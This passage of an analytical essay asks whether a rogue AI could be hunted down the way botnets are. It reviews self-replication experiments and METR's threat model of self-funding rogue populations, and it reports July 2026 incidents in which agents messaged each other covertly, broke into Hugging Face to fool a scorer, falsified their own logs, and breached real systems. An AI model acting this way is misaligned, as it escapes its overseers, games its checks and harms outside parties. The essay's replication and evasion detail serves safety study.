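Differences between countries would also matter, increasingly so as the hunt went on. Suppose two countries start with equal numbers of infected machines, and the number falls by 23% a year in one and 50% in the other. After ten years, about 99% of the remaining infected machines are in the slower country, so further effort in the faster one would achieve almost nothing. For a rogue AI, the differences might be smaller because large data centres are concentrated in fewer countries and companies than home computers are, but a single uncooperative government could matter more.

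Defenders would also have to choose, as Microsoft did with Zeus, between a narrow list of targets that would miss some rogue copies and a broad one that would shut down hospitals and shops too. Copies on rented servers would share data centres, and perhaps whole accounts, with legitimate work. We can't tell from these studies how much of that damage a frightened government would accept.

The figures on operators are much less useful. Some booters reopened within a day because their owners wanted to keep earning money, and many stayed closed because their owners feared prison or had better things to do. A rogue AI would not quit for those reasons. The six weeks that attacks took to recover mostly reflect how fast people open new businesses and how fast customers find them. An AI's copies might replace their losses much faster or, if suitable hardware were scarce, much more slowly. The fall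 in visits to reopened booters may be relevant to an AI that made money by selling services online, since it would need customers who trusted it and could lose them in the same way.

The clean-up figures also come from software that did not react. Conficker's operators had gone, and Mirai did not try to get around the quarantine. A rogue AI might notice that a provider had begun to isolate its machines and move to another provider before it was cut off. So the 92% may be too optimistic for a rogue AI, even when owners are eager to help. Conficker's 37% a year is too pessimistic, because hardly anyone still considered the worm dangerous.

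Counting would be even harder with an AI than with a botnet. One server can run many copies, and a copy can move to another machine and leave nothing running on the first. A report of a million rogue copies could mean a few thousand servers or far more. Defenders would learn more by estimating how many chips the AI was using, because the number of chips limits what it can do, and defenders can find chips and switch them off.

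## Laboratory experiments with self-replicating AI

Botnets are a poor guide to how fast an AI could spread, because their software is thousands of times smaller than a capable model. Since late 2024, several research groups have studied the question in the laboratory by giving a model tools, telling it to copy itself to another machine and recording how far it gets. Self-replication here means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself, or of another model, on another machine without human help. The definition includes other models because in some of the most successful tests a large model copied a much smaller one.

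### From copying files to breaking in

In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models to clone themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, in nine. When programs conflicted or hardware failed, the models often closed the other programs or restarted the machine, which the researchers had not expected. In one version of the test, a model also had to set up its copy to make further copies. Each model could already read its own weights and had suitable hardware, so it didn't have to break into anything, and the task was much like installing a large program. The group later reported the same ability in smaller models, including some that run on a personal computer.

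In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, broke self-replication into parts that could be tested separately. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, set tasks in four areas: getting money and computing power, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, starting copies on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. The leading models of the time were good at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating a cloud company's website. They had trouble starting copies on it and keeping their access. The institute did not claim that a model that could do each task separately could also do the whole sequence.

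Palisade Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, tested whether AI agents could also break into the servers they copied themselves to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set up servers with four kinds of security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, obtain login details and start a working model on the server, along with the instructions and software that would let the copy attack the next one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5 in none. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 reached 33% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%. The rise from 6% to 81% took one year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

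The 81% is how often Opus 4.6 succeeded in copying the weights of an open-weight Qwen model, not its own weights, which Anthropic keeps on its own systems. Qwen would therefore have to make any further copies, and the Qwen models succeeded in 6 to 33% of attempts. That might still be enough to keep a chain of copies going, since a copy that fails on one server can try another. The 33% came from a model with only 27 billion weights, running on a single data-centre chip.

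In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open-weight model small enough to fit on one graphics chip. They ran it 15 times, leaving it to spread by itself for seven days on an isolated network of 33 machines. The network included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, all with weaknesses that are common in real companies. On average, the worm gained full control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. Steady growth from one machine to 20 would mean doubling roughly every day and a half, although the worm probably spread faster at first and slowed down as it ran out of machines it could enter.

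This worm ran a model only on machines with a suitable graphics chip, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to those models. A defender therefore couldn't have stopped the worm by switching off a single machine, but disabling every infected machine with a suitable chip would have left the remaining copies unable to plan.

Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed models of this size as too weak for such work, because the models repeat failed attacks and lose track of passwords they have found. Guan and colleagues compensated with software that kept records for the model and supplied technical knowledge when needed. The worm could also read newly published security warnings, and it exploited three flaws made public after the model's training had ended. Conficker relied on one Windows flaw and a few other tricks, so defenders knew what to fix. A worm that picks its attack to suit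 each machine may still have other ways in after one flaw is fixed.

### Anthropic's television boxes

All these models ran on powerful graphics chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether an AI could replicate without them. Both work in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. In their 12 October post, they suggest that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They base this on three separate experiments, and no model did everything in all three.

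One experiment tested whether small models could set up inference on unfamiliar hardware. A Qwen model with 9 billion weights succeeded on eight of nine types, ranging from small hobbyist boards and Apple computers to specialised data-centre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Ordinary malware runs only on the kinds of device its developers built it for, so an AI with this skill would have more machines to choose from.

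The models also got better at copying themselves when they left notes for later copies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A population of copies could thus learn to spread better without anyone retraining the model, though defenders who captured a copy could read the notes too.

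For the second experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. Each box has 4 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for the model they chose, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, so they split the model across 15 boxes. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. The model uses only about 4 billion of its weights for each token, so a model of the same size that used all of them would have run even more slowly.

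The third experiment tested copying across a network. The researchers set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and put an AI agent on one. It had to find the others, transfer files to them and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence on its own. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

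On every machine, the researchers had left open a port that required no login, so GLM-5.2 did not have to break in. Zhou and Freeman therefore describe the result as an upper bound on what would happen with real devices. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, which take up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a Llama model with 8 billion weights instead of copying itself. The Llama copies could not have continued the work alone, so switching off the server running GLM-5.2 would have ended the spread. Zhou and Freeman expect a real replicator to have no such central point.

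### Thinking at 0.39 tokens per second

At 0.39 tokens per second, a model writes around 18 words of English a minute, less than half the speed of an average typist. An AI agent has to write much more than its final answer, including its reasoning and every command it gives.

For comparison, *GLM-5.2 (unpruned) @ 200K context on 4× DGX Spark*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports that a compressed version of GLM-5.2 ran at 27 tokens per second on four desktop computers built for AI. These computers cost several thousand dollars each.

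| Length of output | Gemma 4 on 15 television boxes | GLM-5.2 on four desktop AI computers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens (a short email) | 9 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 5,000 tokens (a small task) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100,000 tokens (a long technical job) | 3 days | 1 hour |

According to Tom's Hardware, Zhou and Freeman estimate that the technical work of installing a model on a new device would take the 26-billion-weight model 71 to 150 hours and the 9-billion-weight model 28 to 51 hours, at the speeds they measured on the boxes. A conventional worm, by contrast, can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

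If each copy of the larger model made one new copy in that time, with no failures, the population would double every three to six days. This fits the post's estimate of days and includes the five-day doubling time in the simple growth model. To stop the growth, defenders would have to remove between 10 and 21% of the copies every day. Quarantining customers with Mirai removed the equivalent of about 16.5% a day, which would shrink a population that doubles every six days but not one that doubles every three.

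The real rate could be lower or higher than this. Even if each installation took only three days, a copy would need more time to find its next targets, and some attempts would fail. But once a model has worked out the installation steps for one kind of machine, it can turn them into an ordinary program and run that on others of the same kind. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid like this, in which conventional code does the routine work and the AI steps in only when something unexpected happens. The hybrid would spread much faster than a pure AI replicator, but most of the time it would also look like an ordinary botnet, which defenders know how to fight.

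Keeping 15 boxes running together would itself be a problem. Infections with Mozi, the abandoned botnet of routers and video recorders, lasted about two days on average. If infections of television boxes lasted no longer, a group of 15 would lose one about every three hours, and the model would write only about 4,500 tokens between losses. Software that survived a restart would last longer, but even if the average infection lasted 100 days, the group would lose a box every week. The AI could keep spare boxes ready, but then it could run fewer copies. The test boxes also shared a fast local network, whereas hacked boxes would usually be in 15 different homes.

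Zhou and Freeman also calculated what a very large botnet could do. Kimwolf had more than two million devices at its peak. With each group of 15 devices running one copy of the Gemma model, the botnet could run about 133,000 copies. Their combined output would only match that of roughly 40 H100s, a data-centre chip that first came out in 2022. Forty H100s fill five ordinary AI servers and would cost $80 an hour to rent, at $2 per chip. The estimate is very rough, because a real replicator would find some better machines among the two million. But even if the botnet's output were ten times higher, it would still be tiny compared with that of a single large data centre.

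Tom's Hardware objects that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of work, even at the fastest installation speed. The elapsed time would be shorter, because a growing number of copies would share the work. Getting from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, or between seven and fifteen weeks at three to six days each, if nobody interferes and suitable devices don't run out. The copies' low output is a bigger limit. A hundred thousand slow copies could each write a fraudulent email at the same time, but they could not work together to solve one difficult problem a hundred thousand times faster.

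A rogue AI running on television boxes would therefore be slow to plan and react. When police seized Aisuru's domains in March 2026, its operators put up new servers within days. An AI on 15 boxes would need hours to write a few pages analyzing such a seizure.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect a model with about 30 billion weights to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They measured that rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale. They call the date a rough estimate and say that small replicators may be possible soon after.

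Models with equal scores on a general index may not be equally good at this job. Small models often do better on short test questions than on long tasks, where one forgotten detail can ruin hours of work. In the eight-machine test, they failed on the long tasks. Chris Canal, whom Bonifacic (2026) interviewed at the end of October for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, would have said summer 2027.

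The earlier experiments suggest that the forecast date may be too late, at least on good hardware. In May, Air and colleagues saw a model with 27 billion weights break into a server and start a working copy of itself in a third of its attempts. Guan and colleagues' worm ran for a week on a model that fits on one chip. The small models in Anthropic's test faced a different task with different supporting software, and those differences may matter as much as model size. A criminal who wanted a small model to replicate would presumably give it the best supporting software he could find.

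But the forecast concerns only what the model can do, so even if it comes true on time, the television boxes would be as slow as before. Owners keep such devices for years, so most of any speedup would have to come from models that need fewer tokens for a job or fewer weights for each token. The 27-billion-weight Qwen model uses all its weights for every token, nearly seven times as many as Gemma. If speed fell in proportion, the boxes would take about 17 seconds per token.

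A rogue AI could also use better machines. The four desktop computers in the forum post run the same model that completed the sequence, at about 70 times the speed of the television boxes. But such computers are much rarer than television boxes, and their owners would notice an intruder sooner. An AI could combine the two, as the Toronto worm did, by having a few strong machines run the model for many weak ones. This would solve most of the speed problem, but defenders would again have a small group of important machines to look for.

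### Open doors and heavy files

Most of the criticism of the October post concerns the gap between the experiments and the warning. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. The experiment, he wrote, "was engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a journalist at The Register. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also warned against exaggeration. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for when models become capable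 enough.

Kurtzer is right that nothing in the post shows a small model replicating by itself on consumer devices. His point about instructions is weaker. All the experiments from Fudan onwards told the models to spread, because they tested whether a model could spread, not whether it would choose to. People who wanted to release a worm would give it the same instruction. The missing login matters more, since getting in is normally the hard part. Palisade and the Toronto group did make their models break in, but the machines had powerful chips, and the researchers had planted the weaknesses. Even combined, these results don't show that a small model could break into a television box and run there.

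Michael Bailey, a co-author of the main academic study of Mirai, told Bonifacic that Anthropic had not tested worm behaviour. A worm finds its own way into each new machine, and every infected machine then spreads the attack. In Anthropic's test, the machines were open, and one model on an outside server did all the work.

An AI may be very good at installing itself, but it first has to get into the device, and changing the password or updating the software can stop it there, as it would stop Mirai. In NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, Zhou and Freeman recommend quarantine by internet providers and say they would like manufacturers outside Britain to follow the British rules against default passwords. Ordinary security would work less well against an AI that could invent a new attack for each device. Guan and colleagues' worm could do this to some extent, but it too relied on well-known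 kinds of weakness.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who tests companies by attacking them, compared the Palisade study's test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. An AI that breaks into a new machine has to move its weights there, and sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network every time would attract attention. He told The Guardian, as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, that for a skilled attacker this would be like swinging a ball and chain around a china shop. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about rogue AI than about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks.

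O'Reilly's objection is strong for large models in well-run companies but weaker for the small models in the later experiments. At half a byte per weight, a model with 26 billion weights takes up 13 gigabytes, about as much as two hours of video in the highest common quality. Few people monitor their home network for a transfer of that size. Zhou and Freeman add that an infected machine could download the weights from a public website instead of from another infected machine. But the website's owners could then notice the downloads and block them. According to Tom's Hardware, a model split across many devices would still be detectable, because the devices have to exchange data constantly.

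O'Reilly's objection doesn't apply to agents that copy only a few small files and use a model running elsewhere. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, discusses such agents, including OpenClaw. It describes them as unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but able to cause harm much as computer viruses do and potentially about as hard to shut down. However, a company that runs the model can still close their accounts.

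### Spreading without a hunt

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, said after the May study that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The study supports only the part about copying. Nobody tried to find and remove the copies in any of the experiments. In the growth model's terms, the researchers measured the spread rate under favourable conditions, with a removal rate of zero.

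Guan and colleagues left out concealment to avoid helping criminals. Their worm did not cover its tracks or reduce its network traffic, and it had no tools for doing so. A defender with ordinary monitoring software might have found it within hours. A version built to hide might have lasted much longer, but it would probably have spread more slowly, because scanning a network and moving large files make a worm conspicuous.

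The part of RepliBench about keeping access to a machine comes closest to testing survival, and the models did poorly on it. Those models date from early 2025 or before. Given the rise from 6% to 81% in Palisade's test, their poor results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Zhou and Freeman nevertheless think people should prepare for a world where slow replicators on badly protected devices "are here to stay". Their main reason is that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off. But defenders took over Sality, which had no central point either. Mozi is better evidence for their view, because it survives with nobody running it. A slow AI replicator could persist in the same way if its spread kept up with removals, and it might then do as little harm as Mozi does. Zhou and Freeman are more concerned about faster replicators that could get into better-protected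 machines or steal access to large models, and they regard slow ones as an early sign of these.

Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network, but not the worm itself, so that other researchers can test defences. Researchers with approved access to the worm could run a better experiment by letting it spread for a few days, bringing in a team of defenders who don't know which machines it has reached, and counting the copies left at the end of the week.

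## Risk assessments and incidents: could a hidden AI population supply itself?

When a copy of an AI reaches a new machine, someone has to pay for the hardware and electricity. Either the machine's owner pays without knowing what they are used for, or the AI has to find the money. The laboratory experiments did not test this, because the researchers provided the machines. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made the first detailed estimate of whether rogue agents could cover their own costs.

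### METR's estimate of 2024

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, describes how a rogue population might build up. First, a capable model spreads beyond its developer's control because the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the model copies them out itself. Some agents running on the model then begin operating without human control, either by accident or because someone deliberately releases them. They earn money, spend it on computing power and run more copies. They spread out their hardware so that the authorities can't shut it all down at once, and eventually become numerous enough to do serious harm.

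To estimate income, METR looked at business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier or a boss and gets a company to pay into the wrong account. It estimated that rogue agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That is plausible but a little high. Victims reported losses of about $2.9 billion to the FBI in 2023, and 5% of that is $145 million. The real market is larger, since many victims never report the fraud and the FBI hears mostly from Americans, but banks recover some of the transfers and the people who move stolen money take a cut.

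Agents have no legal identity, which makes it harder for them to buy or rent chips, but METR did not think this would stop them. It estimated that gaming graphics cards, which anyone can buy in a shop, made up about a tenth of the world's capacity for running models. After talking to specialists, METR also concluded that if the agents took competent precautions, it would be impractical for the authorities to find and shut down most of the hidden clusters.

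That proviso matters a great deal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the agents it tested early in 2026 could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. Human criminals often fail at stealth too. The man accused of running Kimwolf, for example, did little to hide who he was. Thousands of AI copies would have to avoid such mistakes for years, and they would tend to make the same ones.

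METR found no decisive barrier to any stage, but it gave the threat a lower priority than others. The scenario requires a series of uncertain steps to succeed, and METR was unsure that agents who managed them all would matter much compared with the people who could misuse the same models. Its staff also disagreed about whether a rogue population would ever reach the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

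The first stage has become easier since then, though the later stages remain untested. In 2024, a model that could install other models on unfamiliar machines was mostly hypothetical. By October 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which did this in Anthropic's tests.

### What $200 million a year would buy

Suppose that a rogue population earns $200 million a year and spends it all on renting H100s. At $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year for each H100, it could run about 11,400 of them around the clock. That is slightly above the level METR's staff disagreed about, which would cost $175 million a year at that price. At $3 an hour, the same income would rent only about 7,600.

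The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, and that this total was doubling about every seven months. The rogue population's 11,400 would have been less than 0.08% of that total. If growth continued at the same pace, their share would fall to about 0.025% by December.

This is still a large population in absolute terms. The chips would fill about 1,400 eight-chip servers, which would run about 70,000 agents if each server ran 50 at once. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single set of experiments in July 2026, roughly as many as the entire rogue population would have.

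Renting also compares very well with hijacking cheap devices. By Zhou and Freeman's estimate, a botnet of two million television boxes would match about 40 H100s, which anyone could rent for $700,000 a year. An AI that could steal that much money would have little reason to use the boxes instead, except that a rental provider could close its account.

To support itself, the population has to earn more from each chip than the chip costs. Let r be its income per chip for each hour, s the share of this that it loses to frozen accounts, fees and servers shut down before their rent runs out, and p the hourly rent. It can keep its chips only if

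r(1 − s) ≥ p

If rent is $2 an hour and half the income is lost, each chip has to bring in $4 an hour. With 50 agents on a server, each agent has to bring in about $15 a day. That seems little for a capable fraudster, but all 70,000 agents would have to find victims every day while banks learned to recognise their methods.

If the agents spend everything they keep on renting chips, their number is multiplied by r(1 − s)/p in each billing period. If they pay monthly and keep $2.20 for every $2 of rent, the population grows by 10% a month and doubles in a little over seven months. The world's stock of chips has been growing about as fast, so even a rogue population with a steady 10% monthly profit would only maintain its share of those chips.

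Competition would make that profit hard to sustain. Human gangs can run the same open-weight models on the same rented chips, and they can also visit a bank in person. The more money there is in AI-run fraud, the more gangs will join in, until the income from each chip falls towards its cost. The AI has one advantage here: it could put every dollar back into growth, because it has no leaders taking money out for cars and houses.

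Defenders can therefore attack the supply without finding any copies. In the growth model, a takedown raises the removal rate, while freezing accounts and refunding victims lowers the spread rate, because the remaining copies can't afford new machines. If the agents in the example lost 55% of their income instead of half, they would keep $1.98 of the $4.40 each chip earned per hour, and the population would begin to shrink.

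### A small and shrinking share

Access to chips, as well as money, would limit large rogue populations. The newest chips are going into a small number of very large data centres, whose owners know their big customers and watch for misuse. Governments are also restricting where the best chips can go. Rogue agents would mostly have to use older and weaker hardware while others upgraded. If a rogue population stayed at 11,400 H100-equivalents while the world's total doubled every seven months, its share would fall by nine-tenths in under two years.

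Its models would also fall behind. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Running at 40% of their top speed, all 11,400 chips together would need almost two months to perform that many operations, and would earn nothing in the meantime. They would also have to be in one place with fast connections between them, whereas a hidden population would try to stay scattered. The agents could download newer open-weight models instead, but a new model might not share the old one's goals.

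The usual reply is that survival doesn't require a large share of computing power. One eight-chip server can run a capable open-weight model, and such a server is about one two-millionth of the stock that Epoch AI counted. As models become more efficient, the same server can run better ones. A population running on a few hundred chips, costing a few million dollars a year, could stay far too small to cause a noticeable change in the market for computing power.

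Both arguments can be right, because they concern different things. Whether some copies survive depends on how many machines they have and how fast defenders find them, and hardly at all on how many machines the rest of the world has. Whether they could win an open contest depends heavily on their share of the world's machines, since defenders would use the other 99.9% to run their own AIs. That share is a poor guide to the damage a small population could do. A few people with a dangerous enough weapon can kill a great many others while controlling little else, and AIs running on a few servers may be able to do the same.

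### Hiding at the developer's expense

An AI could avoid needing an income by staying inside the company that runs it. AI companies already run huge numbers of agents on their own chips and pay the bills. In a company with a million H100-equivalents, an unauthorised group of agents using 10,000 would take up only 1% of the capacity. The group would have the newest hardware and possibly the newest models, which a population living on fraud would lack.

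METR calls such a group a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. It concludes that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort by the company to shut it down.

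METR's assessment is the closest thing to an expert judgment on the reversed analogy, in which the AI is the insurgent, and its conclusion for early 2026 is unfavorable to the AI. But the second half of that conclusion depends on someone looking for hidden deployments, and METR expected these to become substantially harder to remove within months. The companies could also have withdrawn from the exercise without any announcement, and METR acknowledges that its wish to stay on good terms with them affected some of its decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

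As for motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks often deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. An AI that cheats to finish a short task has no particular use for a long-lasting secret server, unless its developers give it longer tasks.

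### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. To test whether its models could exploit known software flaws, OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards. Mistakes in the test made some of the tasks impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and found they could leave messages for one another in a system that supplied them with software packages.

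METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the main message board. They were meant to be isolated from one another, but in less than a week they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code.

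Despite this, the agents did not multiply. The board grew when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July and some of them found it. In the growth model, that is a spread rate of zero, and OpenAI paid for every new agent. Nobody has reported a copy of the models running outside OpenAI's own systems.

The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many ended together, but OpenAI can't have caught them by then, because it first detected suspicious activity on 19 July. A population that could support itself would have kept going. If the agents had set up one working copy elsewhere on 11 July, it would have had eight days to multiply before OpenAI detected anything. If the number of copies doubled every five days, there would be three by then. If it doubled roughly every day and a half, as the Toronto worm did, there would be about 40,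 provided there were enough suitable machines.

The message board came back after OpenAI removed it. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had been leaving notes for one another in the package system during training in May. OpenAI took the compromised system offline and rebuilt it in early July, and on 8 July agents found another way to leave messages in the new one. This resembles Kimwolf's operators putting up new servers, except that no surviving agent was defending the board. OpenAI had started new agents in similar conditions, and they arrived at a similar solution. Defenders who delete every rogue copy may therefore get the same result if they run the same model in the same way.

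Some of the agents' behaviour would suit an insurgency well. They divided up the work, and one of them sent out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. Police hunting a botnet can usually trust the logs on a seized server, but investigators of a rogue AI may have to check whether the AI has edited its logs.

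METR's investigation took three researchers six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services, mostly to read records too long for people to get through. At $2 per chip per hour, the same amount would rent an eight-chip server for almost three years. The investigation stopped at 13 July and left out a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, so it can't fully establish what the agents did.

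SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje* reports that OpenAI responded by locking the weights of the model mainly responsible and pausing the training of its largest upcoming model. Removal can be this simple when a company holds the only copy of the weights, but nobody could lock the weights of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Other incidents of that summer

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own security tests. On 30 July it announced three cases in which Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. A mistake in the setup had connected the tests to the internet, and the models took what they found there for part of the exercise. Anthropic's September paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers these cases and a fourth. It concludes that the models acted recklessly and discounted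 signs that their surroundings were real, but finds no evidence that they tried to conceal anything.

The rate of three cases in 140,000 tests is a poor guide to how often a model would do this if it could. Most of the tests presumably had no internet connection, so the models in them could not have escaped.

Anthropic did not report that a copy of Claude had established itself on an outside machine in any of the four cases. However, one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Such a package can do harm after the model stops running, and someone has to find it and remove it. Conficker persisted in the same way, outlasting whoever was directing it.

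Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into three companies. OpenAI also disclosed that some of its agents had used a public wiki as a message board, according to Gulf News. Notes on a public website can outlast the agents that wrote them and influence later ones. But a company or customer still has to start those later agents, and the owners of a wiki can delete a page.

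Several experts object to calling any of this rogue behaviour. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent did what it was asked to do, and cheated. Vishal Misra, a Columbia University computer scientist, tells Gulf News that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blames the Hugging Face attack on negligence.

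They are right that nobody has shown that these agents had a private ambition. But OpenAI did not intend them to attack Hugging Face and had lost control of them for several days, so they meet an ordinary definition of a rogue AI whatever their motive. The objection is stronger when it comes to supply. The agents were trying to get a passing score and had no reason to earn money or find a server of their own, so the fact that none did is weak evidence about what an AI trying to keep itself running would do.

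### Amodei's "persistent botnet"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew a much more alarming conclusion from the Hugging Face attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that is just as badly behaved but more capable could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote this in September 2026, so the period runs from about March to September 2027. He bases the forecast on the attack and on how fast AI is improving, and uses it to argue that companies should slow down.

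A botnet that covered the whole internet would be far larger than any that police have dealt with. Roughly 20 billion devices are connected, and even the 30 million computers that Dutch police attributed to Bredolab, probably a large overcount, would be less than 0.2% of them. But an attacker could cause a crisis without controlling most of them. Gulf News recalls that a security company's faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in 2024. The update came from CrowdStrike, which later led the technical work against Sality, and it disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers.

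Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) notes that some critics had dismissed earlier warnings of this kind as hype. Calling for slower development is an unusual way to promote AI, although it also advertises how powerful the product is. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) describes a more technical objection, that models are too big to move efficiently and could not find enough computing power to operate independently. Anthropic's experiments with television boxes in October were partly an answer to this objection.

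The objection about size doesn't apply to everything Amodei describes. The agents at Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's servers and acted over the network, so they never had to move their weights. A more capable swarm could do the same and build a botnet from ordinary malware small enough for any router. OpenAI could then stop the swarm by switching off its own servers, which would leave the botnet with nobody to direct it, like Conficker and Mozi.

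To persist, the swarm itself would need hardware that its developer doesn't control, and it would have to pay for that hardware or steal it. The critics' point about computing power still applies here, because the AIs most able to seize the whole internet are the large ones in company data centres. Such an AI could persist elsewhere only if its weights got out and it found enough suitable hardware.

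Other experts take the possibility seriously but don't predict when it might happen. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, tells Global News he worries about a worm that can improvise its way into devices and can't be shut down from any single place. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says nobody yet knows how likely AI models are to spread on their own: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed."

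### No known population

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly identified a self-sustaining AI population, one that pays for or steals its own computing power and replaces lost copies without human help. The agents in the summer's incidents ran on their developers' machines, and the laboratory worms ran on machines researchers had set aside for them.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence against a large population than against a small one. A few agents on one rented server could easily escape notice. A population that earned $200 million a year would have thousands of victims, and banks and police would be investigating. But they might well blame a human gang, since an invoice forged by an AI looks much like one forged by a person. So the lack of reports makes a large population unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

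The limits of current models are a better reason to doubt that a hidden AI population exists. The small models that are easiest to hide failed to complete the whole copying process in Anthropic's October tests, and GLM-5.2, which succeeded, needs much more expensive hardware. As far as anyone has said, the most capable models are still under their developers' control.

A population could also last a long time without supporting itself if people supported it, as some states support guerrillas. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* warns that attackers may adopt autonomous groups of agents as a tool. A gang that did so would supply bank accounts and rented servers in return for the profits, and would at first be in charge. Police could break up the arrangement by arresting the gang, if they did so while the agents still needed its money.

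## Crisis exercises and studies of drastic countermeasures

Botnet takedowns leave most of the internet running. If a rogue AI spread faster than such methods could remove it, governments would have to consider measures that harm their own citizens, such as cutting off the internet or destroying electronics. Nobody has used measures this drastic against software, so the evidence about them is much weaker than the evidence on botnets. It comes from crisis role-playing exercises, a technical study by RAND, and fiction.

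### A cyberattack with an unknown culprit

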